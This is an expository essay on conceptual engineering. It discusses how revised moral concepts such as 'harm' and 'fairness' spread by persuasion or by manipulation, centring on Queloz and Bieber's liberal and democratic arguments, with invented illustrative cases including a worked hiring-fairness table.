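# Persuasion and manipulation as ways of spreading revised moral concepts

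## What it means to revise a moral concept and spread the revision

Moral concepts, such as harm, fairness, cruelty and consent, are the ones people use to judge conduct, character and institutions. They shift over time, mostly without anyone planning it. Sometimes, though, a person or an organisation decides that a moral word should mean something different and tries to change its meaning. For instance, the philosopher Kate Manne has proposed that "misogyny" should mean the hostility women face when they defy the expectations of a male-dominated society, rather than an individual's hatred of women. Public arguments over "marriage" have also been partly about what the word should mean.

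A proposal to revise a moral concept raises two questions. The first is whether the revised sense (what the reformer wants the word to mean) is better than the ordinary sense (what it means to most competent speakers now). The second is how to get people to use the word in the new way, since some methods respect their judgement more than others. Philosophers took up the second question late. In *Conceptual Engineering and the Politics of Implementation*, Queloz and Bieber (2021) complained that the politics of conceptual engineering had been left comparatively unexplored, and argued that liberal democracies have reason to make conceptual change depend on persuasion.

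### Words, concepts and beliefs

A word belongs to a particular language, and a concept is what a word expresses. "War" and the French "guerre" express the same concept, while "bank" expresses at least two. A person's beliefs about what falls under a concept are distinct from the concept itself, so two historians can share the concept of war and still disagree about whether a certain border clash was a war.

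In practice, it can be hard to tell whether someone is revising a concept or describing something. Suppose a philosopher argues that state-sponsored cyberattacks on central military or civilian targets are always acts of war. *Recent work in the theory of conceptual engineering* (Koch, Löhr and Pinder 2023) introduces the subject with this case and gives three readings of it. The philosopher may be spelling out what our concept of war already covers, stating an overlooked fact about war itself, or proposing that we use "war" in a new sense, whatever it has meant until now. A listener cannot tell from the sentence alone which she is doing, but the sensible reply depends on it. The first two readings call for checking whether the claim is correct, and the third for asking whether the new sense would serve us better.

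A reformer can also introduce a new word instead of changing the meaning of the old one. Chalmers, in *What is Conceptual Engineering and What Should It Be?*, distinguishes same-word engineering, which gives an existing word a new concept to express, from different-word engineering, which uses another word for the new concept. Reformers of moral concepts have an obvious motive to keep the old word. People already think that harm calls for prevention and perhaps redress, and they would not bring those attitudes to a newly coined term. The same attitudes make a change in the word's meaning consequential when people don't notice it.

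### Meanings or habits of mind

Philosophers who want to improve concepts disagree about what concepts are. In *Engineering what?*, Koch sorts them into two camps. The first holds that concepts are word meanings. Herman Cappelen, the best-known member of this camp, describes meanings in terms of extensions and intensions. A word's extension is the set of things it applies to, and its intension is the function that fixes this set for every possible situation. The second camp holds that concepts are psychological structures that explain how people classify things, which inferences they find natural and when they use a given word. Edouard Machery, for example, treats a concept as a set of beliefs, or states much like beliefs, that people retrieve from long-term memory by default whenever they use the concept. A standard example of how a concept can shape inference is the old slur "Boche", which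 leads its users to infer that someone is cruel because he is German, without considering any evidence.

Machery's view blurs the line between concepts and beliefs, because it holds that a concept consists of beliefs. But we can still usefully distinguish the beliefs that come to mind automatically from those a person has to stop and retrieve. For example, someone may sincerely deny that Germans are cruel and still have the thought come to mind automatically.

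On most theories of meaning, what a word means can differ from how people use it and think about it. If a word refers to whatever its first users attached it to, or to whatever experts now apply it to, most speakers can be wrong about what it means. Koch gives the example of Amy, a marine biologist who wants to exclude whales from "fish" in a community where the word covers them. If she changes the word's meaning but not people's habits, her neighbours will mistakenly believe they are still talking about whales when they say "fish". If she changes their habits but not the meaning, they will use the word incorrectly and assert many falsehoods. Koch concludes that a reformer has to work on both at once, and he proposes that every concept has two contents, one for what it refers to and one for how people think about it.

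Habits of classification matter more than meanings to how a revision spreads. Jennifer Nado, whom Koch and colleagues quote, imagines a "God of Semantics" who announces that "marriage" refers only to unions of a man and a woman, and that no change in usage will ever alter this. Nado thinks reformers would carry on exactly as before, trying to get people to classify same-sex couples together with opposite-sex couples. This seems right about what reformers want. But meanings still matter, because listeners rely on them. What a listener may fairly conclude from a sentence depends on what its words mean, or at least on what speaker and listener both take them to mean.

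### From a proposal to its uptake

Conceptual engineering is the practice of assessing concepts and trying to improve them, whereas traditional analysis only describes them. Cappelen's definition, in the introduction to *Conceptual Engineering and Conceptual Ethics* (2020), edited by Burgess, Cappelen and Plunkett, covers assessment, proposed improvements and efforts to implement them. Cappelen writes of "representational devices" where others write "concepts", to avoid taking sides in the dispute just described. A concept may be defective because it leads people to reason badly, does moral or political damage, holds back a science or is incoherent. An engineer who finds a defect can accept it, drop the concept, improve the concept, or replace it for certain purposes.

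Many philosophers stop after proposing a revised concept in a journal. Uptake occurs when people come to use the revised concept in their own speech and thought, and the problem of bringing this about is known as the implementation challenge. Cappelen thinks the factors that fix meanings are too messy to understand and, in any case, beyond our control. Steffen Koch is more hopeful. He thinks that if enough speakers use a word for long enough as if it had the new meaning, it eventually acquires that meaning, which gives groups a slow, collective kind of control.

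The difficulty of revising a concept depends largely on how many people need to adopt the revision. Mark Pinder imagines a football pundit who announces that she will use "statistician" for fans who never play but know every number and every rule. If her audience follows her, she succeeds immediately. Someone who wants a whole country to think differently about harm has no comparable method. Even a person who willingly accepts a revision may not be able to make the change alone. Kitsik points out in *Epistemic paternalism via conceptual engineering* that the old concept can continue to influence a person's inferences after that person has decided to use the word in the new way.

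Reformers who want a revised concept to spread widely have, broadly, three options. They can argue openly for the new sense and leave the audience free to reject it, as the philosopher Sally Haslanger did when she proposed redefining "man" and "woman" in terms of social advantage and disadvantage. They can rely on deference by winning over the few speakers whose usage everyone else follows. Or they can repeatedly use the word as if it already had the new sense, without announcing the change.

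### Two examples: "harm" and "fairness"

The two cases that follow are inventions. Their definitions and numbers are stipulations for the sake of illustration, and neither describes an actual institution.

In its ordinary sense, "harm" means damage to someone's interests, such as an injury, a lost job, a ruined reputation or lasting distress. A reformer might widen the word to include exposure to demeaning ideas, even where no further damage follows. This revises the concept, because the exposure would count as harm even if researchers looked for ill effects and found none. If the reformer instead had good evidence that such exposure makes people ill, they could argue that it is harm in the ordinary sense, and anyone who accepted the evidence would gain a new belief about what is harmful while keeping the old concept.

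Suppose a university officer who has adopted the revised sense of "harm" reports that a guest lecture harmed thirty students. She means that they sat through demeaning remarks, which in this case had no further effect. A listener who knows only the ordinary sense concludes that the students were injured, distressed or otherwise damaged. The officer has not lied, because her report is true in the revised sense, but the listener's conclusion is false.

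In the second case, two groups apply for jobs at a firm, and a screening tool picks 40 qualified people from group A, 20 qualified people from group B and nobody else.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Qualified applicants | 50 | 25 |
| Selected (all qualified) | 40 | 20 |
| Selection rate | 40% | 20% |
| Selection rate among the qualified | 80% | 80% |

One sense of "fairness" requires equal acceptance rates across groups, which *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) calls demographic parity. The tool is unfair in this sense because an applicant from group A is twice as likely to be accepted as one from the other group. Another sense concerns how often the tool rejects qualified people and how often it accepts unqualified ones. Data Responsibly's university lecture slides (2025) connect balanced error rates with the idea of a fair contest. The tool does well by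 this standard, since it rejects 20% of the qualified applicants in each group and accepts no unqualified applicants from either.

When a tool selects only qualified people, a group's selection rate is the share of its applicants who are qualified multiplied by the rate at which the tool picks qualified applicants: 0.50 × 0.80 = 0.40 for group A and 0.25 × 0.80 = 0.20 for group B. If the groups differ in the share who are qualified, such a tool cannot equalise both the selection rate and the rate at which it picks qualified applicants, unless it selects nobody. To raise group B's selection rate to 40%, the firm would have to select 40 of that group's 100 applicants, at least 15 of them unqualified. To lower group A's selection rate to 20%, it would have to reject 30 of that group's 50 qualified applicants, and a qualified person would then have a 40% chance of selection in group A and an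 80% chance in group B.

Suppose the vendor, with the 80% figures in mind, tells applicants that the tool is fair. A listener who thinks of fairness as equal selection rates will wrongly conclude that members of the two groups are equally likely to be hired. The misunderstanding can also run the other way. If a critic calls the tool unfair because of the 40% and the 20%, a listener who thinks of fairness in terms of mistakes will wrongly conclude that the tool turns away qualified people more often in group B than in group A.

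The ordinary sense is harder to identify here than with "harm". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness*, some scholars understand fairness as inherently comparative, so that nobody can know what a person is due without knowing how others fare, and they might not count other complaints as complaints about fairness. Hinsch (2026), in *Framing Computational Fairness and Non-Discrimination*, proposes another standard, equal predictive values, as the single test of procedural fairness. A predictive value is the share of the tool's verdicts of a given kind that turn out correct. In both groups, everyone the tool selects is qualified. Among those it rejects, 50 of 60 in group A (83%) and 75 of 80 in group B (94%) are unqualified. The tool therefore passes if one looks only at the people it selects, but fails if one also looks at those it rejects. The listener's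 error does not depend on which sense is ordinary. It occurs when the speaker and listener hold different senses and neither mentions the difference.

### Persuasion, manipulation and bypassing

In these cases, the kind of influence used partly determines how much, if at all, the listener has been wronged. Rational persuasion influences people by openly offering reasons that they can assess and reject. If the officer had argued that demeaning remarks belong in the same category as injuries because both treat a person as worth less than others, her audience could have replied that an insult and a broken arm call for different remedies, and kept the old concept.

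According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), manipulation is typically distinguished from both coercion and rational persuasion. The word usually expresses disapproval, and accounts differ on when it applies. Influence that is neither coercion nor rational persuasion is not always manipulation. Hardly anyone would call dressing up for a job interview manipulative, for example.

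Many writers add that manipulation bypasses reason. Kitsik defines bypassing someone's rationality as influencing their choices, beliefs or behaviour without providing reasons. A pure case is the subliminal advertisement as popularly imagined, which makes people buy a drink without considering whether they want one. Real subliminal advertising almost certainly has no such powerful effect, and much ordinary manipulation, such as nagging or guilt-tripping, is visible to its target.

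The officer's reports are harder to classify as persuasion or manipulation. If she reports "harmed" students month after month, her colleagues may come to react to exposure as they would to an injury, though she has never argued for treating the two alike. But they are awake and hear every word, and any of them could ask her what she means by "harmed".

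## Queloz and Bieber's case for making concept change depend on persuasion

Queloz and Bieber argue that the difficulty of spreading a revised concept is worth protecting. Most philosophers who discuss this difficulty, known as the implementation challenge, see it as a problem to solve, because people keep using the old concept after reformers have designed a better one. But if the challenge disappeared, someone could quickly get a whole society to adopt any concept they chose, and Queloz and Bieber argue that such a society would be neither liberal nor democratic.

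### Control over uptake as a political choice

Some philosophers doubt that this power could exist. Mark Richard compares a new concept to a new allele, or gene variant, which may or may not spread through a population. On this view, the engineer can only introduce a concept and hope that it spreads. Queloz and Bieber answer that people can change the environment in which alleles compete. During the industrial revolution, factory soot blackened the trees, birds ate the pale peppered moths, and the alleles for dark colouring spread. Nobody intended that result, but people can change a concept's environment on purpose, and institutions can come close to guaranteeing its uptake.

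Medicine is one of their examples. The World Health Organization regularly revises its International Classification of Diseases, which helps clinicians, insurers, drug companies, regulators and lawyers change their concepts together. The profession also controls training, admission and promotion, and has a strong practical motive to use this control because much depends on doctors meaning the same thing by a diagnosis. Similarly, a central authority in each legal jurisdiction settles which concepts apply, and law students spend years learning those concepts and the rules for revising them.

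None of this requires control over meanings, which Cappelen thinks nobody has. A body that licenses doctors can get them to classify patients its way, whatever fixes the meaning of "disease". Queloz and Bieber conclude that how much control anyone has over uptake depends on which institutions a society decides to build. So even if reformers have little control over a word like "fairness" today, that could change.

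The argument is weaker for whole societies than for professions. Doctors learn most of their technical terms as adults, from people with authority over them, and can lose their licences, whereas citizens have no licence that could be revoked for using "fair" in the wrong sense. For examples of wider control, Queloz and Bieber cite totalitarian states and fiction, including Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, in which sleeping children hear the same lesson about the merits of their caste thousands of times. They admit that Huxley exaggerated what conditioning can do, but their argument does not require total control. They use the extreme case because it is vivid, and they claim that its dangers are present to a lesser degree wherever someone gains a larger share of control.

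### The liberal argument

Their first argument adapts a view of politics from the political theorist Judith Shklar's *The Liberalism of Fear* (1989). As Hall (2023) explains in *Complacent and Conservative?*, Shklar started from the greatest evil in politics, which she took to be cruelty and the fear it inspires. Other liberals had tended to start from something good, such as the protection of natural rights (John Locke) or a free society in which people could develop their characters (John Stuart Mill). Shklar thought that people who hold power are likely to abuse it unless someone prevents them, so she wanted to keep dividing power and to rely on voluntary associations to check governments and other powerful bodies.

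Queloz and Bieber argue that people can change concepts for the worse as well as for the better. In George Orwell's *1984*, the regime removes the political sense of "equal", so that "all men are equal" can only mean, absurdly, that everyone has the same size, weight or strength. Anyone with the power to install an improved concept of equality throughout a society could also install the regime's. Because power changes hands and its holders can change their minds, a society should create only as much of this power as it would be prepared to see in the wrong hands, even if the first people to hold it would use it well.

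The wrong hands may belong to private actors as well as the state. Shklar divided the political world into the weak and the powerful rather than the public and the private, and she thought a feeble state can be the main danger if it cannot stop powerful private actors from exploiting everyone else. Queloz and Bieber add that the powerful may include people with ideological influence.

Shklar's fear differs from Queloz and Bieber's. Hall quotes her definition of cruelty as the deliberate infliction of physical, and secondarily emotional, pain by the strong on the weak, and a new definition of "equal" does not by itself cause anyone pain. Queloz and Bieber can reply that Shklar refused to call a theory liberal if it gave public authorities an unconditional right to impose even a vocabulary. The philosopher Bernard Williams, who allied his political theory to hers, suggests in *In the Beginning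 Was the Deed* (2005) that when things go well, people's ideas of what they should fear, and of what counts as an attack on the self, can expand. Citizens who no longer fear the police may reasonably start to fear control over their vocabulary. The newer fear presumably weighs less than the older one, but Queloz and Bieber can accept this, because outside the extreme case they claim only to have found a reason that others might outweigh.

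One objection is that imposing a concept is milder than imposing a belief. A government that makes its citizens believe it is legitimate settles the matter, whereas one that gives them a concept of legitimacy leaves them to judge whether it qualifies. Queloz and Bieber reply that a concept can leave its users "nothing else to think", a phrase they take from the philosopher David Wiggins. Suppose that a government which has kept order for ten years teaches its citizens that a legitimate government is one that keeps order. They remain free to judge, but anyone who knows the facts will judge in its favour. Queloz's more general explanation of this power, in *The Ethics of Conceptualization* (2025), is that concepts determine what people can recognise as a reason for what. The citizens in the example would see a riot, but not a cancelled election, as a reason to doubt their government's legitimacy.

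The reply works best for concepts that someone has designed to produce a particular verdict, and the widened sense of "harm" comes close. Anyone who uses "harm" in that sense, and knows that thirty students sat through demeaning remarks, has to conclude that the lecture harmed them. But people can resist a verdict as long as they have another concept to compare it with. The citizens who must call their government legitimate can still call it undemocratic, and the lecture's defenders can still say that it left nobody worse off. Orwell's regime understood this, so it set out to remove the old sense of "equal" as well as to teach the new one.

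A harder objection is that making all concepts hard to change may preserve the oppressive ones a society already has. Queloz and Bieber call this the counter-productivity worry. If Manne is right, for example, the ordinary sense of "misogyny" hides much of the hostility women face, and slow persuasion leaves it hidden for longer. Queloz and Bieber reply that a liberal of Shklar's kind mainly fears abuses of power, and regards conceptual oppression as only one product of such abuse, "and hardly the worst". They also doubt that a new power over concepts would help, because the people most likely to capture it already have power and tend to benefit from the oppressive concepts. Even if reformers won control of it and used it well, the power would still be there for their successors.

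The doubt about capture is a much stronger reply than the claim that liberals have worse things to fear. Anyone who makes that claim is telling a woman whose mistreatment has no name that her problem ranks low on someone else's list, and she has no reason to accept the ranking. The risk of capture gives her a reason of her own to be wary of enforcement, since an institution that could install Manne's concept could also get rid of it. Hall defends Shklar against a related charge from the historian Samuel Moyn and the political theorist Katrina Forrester, that her liberalism is complacent about society as it stands. On Hall's reading, anyone who looks at politics from the position of the weak will find plenty to condemn in existing institutions. So a liberal of fear can want oppressive concepts to change. But wanting the change does not speed it up, and Queloz and Bieber accept that doing without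 enforcement is not always efficient.

### The democratic argument

A society might hope to avoid these dangers by voting on its concepts. Queloz and Bieber agree that experts alone cannot settle which revisions count as improvements, because people disagree about the goals a concept should serve, and even when they agree on a goal, they cannot be sure which concept will serve it. Nietzsche abhorred nationalism and antisemitism, yet movements devoted to both exploited his idea of the *Übermensch*. Moyn has argued that the seemingly harmless concept of human rights helped to legitimise Western interventions in former colonies and worsened global inequality by directing attention to whether people have enough. Elected representatives could vote on such questions and have an agency enforce their decisions, which would make concept change easy and apparently democratic.

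Queloz and Bieber use a thought experiment about a Ministry of Conceptual Engineering to explain why they think this would not work. The country they describe has open elections and majority voting, but the ministry can largely determine which concepts people use in any area of life. For example, voters at one election might judge the candidates using concepts that no government chose for them. The winners then have the ministry spread new concepts of legitimacy and the public interest, so at the next election voters judge the government's record in terms the government has supplied. Queloz and Bieber say that such a government could distort people's understanding of their own interests, narrow their sense of what is possible and bias their votes. Even with a secret ballot and an honest count, the election would then be a much weaker check on the people in power.

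The problem is therefore the ministry's effect on later decisions, which a vote beforehand cannot fix. Democracy, on this account, requires the consent of the governed, and consent matters because it limits what the powerful can do. If the powerful decide what counts as a legitimate use of power, they can obtain consent to anything. Queloz and Bieber say that "the engineering of consent", a phrase they borrow from the public relations pioneer Edward Bernays, does not produce real consent.

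Williams defends a similar idea, the critical theory principle, which holds that people's acceptance of a justification does not count if the coercive power being justified produced that acceptance. He thinks the principle is sound but hard to apply, because someone has to decide what counts as "produced by". Aytac (2022), in *Political Realism and Epistemic Constraints*, argues that the principle is in tension with Williams's own realism, which derives political norms from practices inherent in political life.

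The difficulty of applying the principle also affects the argument about the ministry. Most citizens of democracies learn what "democracy" means partly in schools that the state funds or regulates. If that makes their consent a product of state power, hardly any modern democracy has real consent. If it doesn't, the ministry must differ from the schools in some relevant way. Part of the difference is surely that pupils also hear from parents, newspapers and rival parties, and can later use what they learned at school against the government that taught them. The ministry would have to silence or outweigh all these other influences. Queloz and Bieber come close to saying this when they require that the power to determine the terms in which people think be spread across society.

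### What they conclude

Queloz and Bieber are categorical about the extreme case: a society cannot give anyone the power to control its concepts across the board and remain liberal or democratic. For less extreme cases, they say only that liberal democratic ideals provide pro tanto reasons to keep the spread of revised concepts difficult "by making it require persuasion". Other reasons can outweigh these. They also apply only to people who hold the ideals, and they weaken as the amount of control shrinks. A measure that made concepts slightly easier to change might make a society slightly less liberal and democratic and still be worth adopting. Queloz and Bieber say that how much of this to accept is a political question that nobody can answer by theorizing alone.

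They also make exceptions for fields that depend on shared technical terms, such as medicine and law. Elsewhere, they still want some regulation of how concepts compete. They doubt that social networks and bot farms will lead people to the concepts they really want, and they wonder whether Gresham's law, by which bad money drives out good, might hold for concepts too. Even universities and courts, which highly value free thought and speech, regulate who can speak and when.

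Queloz and Bieber most want to preserve an "enforcement gap": people and institutions may claim the authority to tell others which concepts to use, but outside the exceptional fields they should not have the power to make them comply. Haslanger, for example, can publish a definition of "woman" and argue that everyone ought to adopt it, but she cannot fine people who keep using the old one.

### Persuasion that involves more than reasons

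Queloz and Bieber say that the distinction between acceptable and unacceptable control over uptake does not match the distinction between rational argument and merely causal force or coercion. Their "persuasion" is thus broader than rational persuasion, and it comes in acceptable and unacceptable forms. Although the phrase "require persuasion" suggests it, they do not hold that every change to a concept must come about through reasons that people can assess and reject.

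Nobody can cleanly separate reasons from other influences. Even the purest real arguments involve something like charisma. A lecturer may convince her students partly because her reasons are good and partly because she is funny, confident and famous, and the students could not say how much each contributed. The philosopher Jürgen Habermas described an ideal speech situation, in which power does not distort the discussion. Queloz and Bieber reply that if we ruled out every concept that spread partly through power, we would have no concepts left.

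They also point to children's schooling. Pupils learn to use concepts that an earlier generation of mathematicians, historians and biologists developed or promoted, and they do so uncritically, before they can reflect on them. Many attend only because they have to. Queloz and Bieber quote a passage from another of Williams's books, where he observes that a good teacher makes this coercion unnecessary but replaces it with "other powers of persuasion". A seven-year-old who hears that a square is a kind of rectangle may well think this wrong, but hardly anyone objects when her answers are marked without her agreement.

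Queloz and Bieber appeal to political values to explain why a society should accept control over the concept "rectangle" but refuse it for "justice". They argue that liberal democracies refrain from controlling political concepts because rulers could abuse that control, and because citizens should be free to understand legitimacy, equality, liberty and justice differently from one another and from the state. They present this as only part of the answer. They admit that, beyond these limits, liberal thought has few ways to tell good control from bad, and they name the harm principle as one of them.

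Queloz and Bieber do not discuss a difficulty that this example creates. Under Mill's harm principle, society may use its power against a person's will only to prevent harm to others. How much power this allows depends on what counts as harm. If the word comes to cover exposure to demeaning ideas, the principle no longer rules out banning a lecture that it used to protect, and nobody will have had to argue for an exception. "Harm" is thus more like "legitimacy" than "rectangle", because a change in its meaning can change what people think the authorities may do. "Fairness" is similarly close to "justice". The reasons for leaving political concepts free of control therefore apply almost in full to "harm" and "fairness".

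### Three checks on institutional control

Where a society does give some body control over which concepts people adopt, Queloz and Bieber propose three checks on it. Its power should be restricted to a particular domain. It should be transparent and declare that it is revising concepts, ideally as philosophers do when they stipulate a new definition and give reasons for adopting it. And the people in charge should be accountable for their decisions, for instance because members can vote them out.

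The checks support one another. People outside the field still think in their own terms, so they can judge what happens inside it. If a medical association redefined a disorder to suit drug companies, it would have to face patients, journalists and legislators who had never adopted the new definition. But this protection is weaker when a concept is also used outside its original field. By Queloz and Bieber's own account, the classification of diseases coordinates insurers, lawyers and policymakers as well as clinicians, so a change that begins in medicine can affect who receives a payment. They acknowledge that drawing lines between domains is difficult.

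The case of the university officer shows how much depends on those lines. Suppose she gets her widened sense of "harm" into the student conduct code. The code applies only on campus, it prints the definition and a rationale, and an elected senate can repeal it. The arrangement does fairly well on all three checks. She then tells a local newspaper that a guest lecture harmed thirty students. Its readers are outside the university, have never seen the code and did not elect the senate. She is using the word as she did on campus, but none of the checks protects these readers.

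Transparency is the check that carries over most easily to speakers with no official power, such as a columnist, a charity or an AI assistant, but people constantly fail to meet it in ordinary talk. Queloz and Bieber mention work by the philosophers David Plunkett and Tim Sundell, who think that people often negotiate over which concept a word should express without ever mentioning words or concepts. Two people who argue about whether a tax is "fair" may agree on all its effects and be competing over what "fair" should mean. They sound as if they disagree about the tax, and they may think so themselves. If such exchanges are as common as Plunkett and Sundell believe, much of the open competition between concepts that liberal democracies want happens without anyone saying so.

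### Influence without enforcement

Queloz and Bieber describe the dangerous power as the ability both to prescribe a concept and to enforce its quick uptake. The enforcement gap leaves everyone free to prescribe. Read literally, their argument does not apply to most people who spread a moral word in a new sense, because they cannot enforce anything. Someone who simply repeats a word until others copy them is therefore doing something permitted.

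Yet some of their own examples involve little or no enforcement. They observe that the most effective ways of controlling uptake also tend to evade scrutiny, and they mention advertisers and spin doctors, who coax people into using a concept without announcing it. They quote at length from Victor Klemperer's account of how the Nazis changed the concept of heroism, mostly by repetition. They also say that a corporation could hold the power they fear. In all these cases, someone can get many people to adopt a concept without having to convince them. Punishment is one way to do this, but there is no obvious reason to fear such power only when it relies on punishment.

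If this is right, the liberal argument applies to more than enforcement. It also gives a reason to be wary of anyone who can change how a large population uses a word, especially when few others have comparable reach and people rarely notice the change. A columnist has rivals, and her readers can put the paper down. If one company supplied most of a country's news, its house style for "fair" or "terrorist" would matter much more, even if it never punished a reader for disagreeing. It is hard to say how much more from the Nazi case, because that regime could also censor competing ideas and police dissent, so its success doesn't show how far repetition alone would have gone.

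The democratic argument is harder to extend to companies. Under Williams's principle, acceptance does not count if it was produced by the power that needs justifying, and a company that changes what people mean by "harm" is not usually asking them to accept its rule. Voters may then judge their government with concepts that the company chose, which is bad for democracy, but the government has not manufactured their consent. The argument applies more directly when a company influences the concepts people use to judge it. If a social media platform leads its users to think that they have consented to anything they could have switched off, it has partly produced their consent to its use of their data, much as the ministry produced the citizens' consent.

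A fair objection to Queloz and Bieber is that they consider only top-down control, although influence on concepts doesn't always come from a company or a ministry. Their argument is also about how much power anyone should have, which makes it a poor guide to a single conversation. The university officer has almost no power over a country's concepts, and a society full of people like her, all promoting different senses of "harm" and none able to impose one, is close to what they recommend. But even if there were no danger of top-down control, people who read her remarks in the newspaper may still have a complaint, because they came away believing something false about thirty students and she gave them no reason to use the word her way.

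## What counts as a reason to adopt a revised concept

If the officer had tried to give the newspaper's readers a reason to use "harm" her way, she would have faced a difficulty that people who argue about facts do not have. If she says that thirty students lost sleep after the lecture, a reporter can ask the students. But concepts are not true or false, so no interview can show that "harm" ought to cover exposure to demeaning remarks. A survey could show what most speakers mean by the word, but she already knows that and wants them to mean something else.

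A claim that people should use a word in a particular sense can be well or badly supported, and rational persuasion about a concept consists of openly offering reasons for such a claim. Queloz (2022), in *Function-Based Conceptual Engineering and the Authority Problem*, calls these reasons for concept use and distinguishes them from the reasons people have once they are using a concept. In his example, people's wish to stay safe gives them a reason to have the concept of fire. Smoke and flames then give them a reason to apply it, and once they apply it they have a reason to keep their distance. Someone who points at the smoke is not defending the concept. Similarly, an officer who lists a lecturer's remarks has shown only that the lecture meets her definition of "harm", not that others should adopt that definition.

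### Four kinds of reason

In *Conceptual engineering*, Thomasson (2021) lists the situations that call for conceptual change and gives each its own standard of success. If a concept leads to paradoxes, a revision succeeds by resolving them. A concept may also serve its purpose badly. "Fish", as a word for sea creatures generally, was no use for forming biological generalisations, and a narrower concept worked better. People may have a new purpose that no existing concept serves, as when someone introduced the term "homophobia". Finally, a concept may serve a bad purpose well. A racial slur leads its users to treat people with contempt because of their ancestry, and a reformer succeeds by breaking that habit.

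These reasons call for different evidence. A logician can check by reasoning alone whether a new definition removes a paradox, but a claim about social effects is a prediction that may be wrong. Some reformers want "disability" to mean a mere difference between bodies rather than a bad one, so that people stop thinking of disabled people as inferior. Flanigan and Davis (2022) point out in their draft essay *Plain Language Politics* that the same change could weaken support for disability benefits.

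Social effects can also look like the wrong kind of reason to adopt a concept. People who adopt a concept of moral rightness because it is useful to them may seem to have missed the point of morality. Queloz replies that a concept can be useful because its users don't think about its usefulness. A society may benefit from having members who keep promises because it is right to keep them. But the benefit has to matter to the people who are to adopt the concept. If the officer wants a wider sense of "harm" because it would bring her office a bigger budget, her reason for promoting it gives the students no reason to accept it.

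### The authority problem

A reformer who urges people to adopt a concept has to explain why they should let it shape their thought and conduct. Queloz calls this task the "authority problem". Philosophers often answer that the new concept is more precise or more consistent. In logic this may be enough, because logicians already want consistency. Kevin Scharp, for instance, proposed replacing the concept of truth with two concepts that avoid its paradoxes, at first limiting the proposal to contexts where avoiding paradox is the main concern.

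Greater precision is often not enough reason to adopt a revised concept. Queloz borrows an analogy from Wittgenstein, in which someone who asks for a bread knife would not be satisfied with a razor blade just because it is sharper. Michael Tooley, for example, tried to make the vague everyday concept of a person precise enough to bring order to debates about abortion. Suppose that a precise concept of this sort permits infanticide in cases where the everyday concept condemns it. People who find that result revolting will not accept it for the sake of precision, and it is hard to see why they should.

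Consistency can even make a concept worse. Ronald Dworkin wanted to define liberty so that it could not conflict with equality, so he counted as liberty only what people have an equal right to. If a state justly bans private schools to give children an equal start, then on Dworkin's definition the parents who wanted those schools have lost no liberty. Williams objected that people care about liberty because they do not want to be in someone else's power, and that a new definition does nothing about this concern. The parents still have less say over their children's education than before. Telling them that they have misunderstood the word is disrespectful and imprudent, since democracies depend on the losers of a vote accepting the result. Queloz concludes that our concepts of liberty and equality should conflict because the concerns behind them conflict.

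Queloz's own solution is to argue from the audience's concerns, meaning their needs, interests and aims, including moral ones. The reformer shows that the new concept would help the audience to better satisfy a concern they already have, which gives them a pro tanto reason to adopt it. Queloz prefers present concerns to a concept's history because a concept may have survived by serving ends that its users now reject. For example, a feminist who thinks that a concept spread because it helped men to dominate women would not want it to serve that end more efficiently.

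On this account, a concept can have authority for some people and not for others, and two groups who want different concepts of liberty may both be right about what serves them. The drawback is that someone who does not care whether women face hostility has no reason of this kind to adopt Manne's concept of misogyny. Queloz can add that the rest of us may still criticise him, using concepts we have good reason to hold. But that criticism doesn't itself give him a reason to adopt the concept, so a reformer who wants to persuade him would have to find something else he cares about.

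### Arguing over a word by using it

People rarely defend a concept this explicitly. More often they use the word their way and object when others don't. Plunkett and Sundell (2013), in *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms*, call such a dispute a metalinguistic negotiation. They take an example from the philosopher Peter Ludlow, who heard a heated debate on sports radio about whether the racehorse Secretariat belonged on a list of the century's greatest athletes. Everyone knew how fast Secretariat was and what he had won, but some speakers applied "athlete" to animals and others never did. On Plunkett and Sundell's analysis, each side said something true in its own sense of the word, and they disagreed about which sense was the better one to use. This mattered to them because "athlete" is a word of praise.

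Saying only "Secretariat is an athlete" promotes a wider sense of "athlete" without giving hearers a reason to adopt it. Suppose a caller adds that the horse trained every day and beat all his rivals. These facts support the wider sense if the list of athletes is meant to honour physical feats, but they support it much less if the list is meant to honour discipline and choice. The caller has given only part of a reason, and hearers must work out for themselves what the list is meant to honour.

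Hearers may not realise that the question is about a word. Plunkett and Sundell think the difference between arguing about a word and arguing about its subject is too subtle for most people to have any intuitions about it. They see something similar in Charles Stevenson's older idea of persuasive definitions. A hearer who mistakes a proposal about how to use a word for a factual report will check it in the wrong way, for example by looking up a racehorse's times when the proposal is to count horses as athletes.

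How easily hearers notice depends on what else they know. Plunkett and Sundell borrow a case from the linguist Chris Barker. Normally, people who hear "Feynman is tall" learn something about Feynman's height. But if a visitor can see Feynman across the room and has just asked what counts as tall in this country, she learns about the local standard instead. The officer's report works similarly. Colleagues who attended the lecture know what happened, so they can tell that she is using "harm" broadly, and they can object to it. The newspaper's readers, who were not there, assume they know what the word means and take the report as news about the students.

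The stakes are higher with "torture". The United Nations definition covers severe physical or mental suffering inflicted to obtain information or to punish, but the US Justice Department at one time required pain as intense as that accompanying death, organ failure or the permanent loss of a significant bodily function. An official using the department's definition could deny that waterboarding was torture, and a citizen who had never seen that definition would conclude that waterboarding did not cause severe suffering. To persuade her openly, the official would have had to argue that severe suffering below the department's threshold should not be called torture, which most audiences would have challenged.

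### An open argument for widening "harm"

The officer could have made her case openly too. She could have stated the ordinary sense of the word and her own, which also covers exposure to demeaning ideas even when no damage follows. Then she could have said which cases the two senses classify differently.

| Case | Ordinary sense | Revised sense |
|---|---|---|
| A student is too distressed by the lecture to work for a month | Harm | Harm |
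| A student sits through the lecture and is unaffected | No harm | Harm |
| A historian reads hate propaganda in an archive and is unaffected | No harm | Harm |
| A student is bored by a lecture on tax law | No harm | No harm |

To show the gain, she might say that a university which responds only to damage makes students prove that they have suffered. A student who falls apart when a lecturer treats them with contempt can then complain, but one who shrugs it off can't, even though the lecturer treated them alike. Anyone who already cares about students' equal standing has some reason to want a word that covers both cases. Queloz recommends this form of argument.

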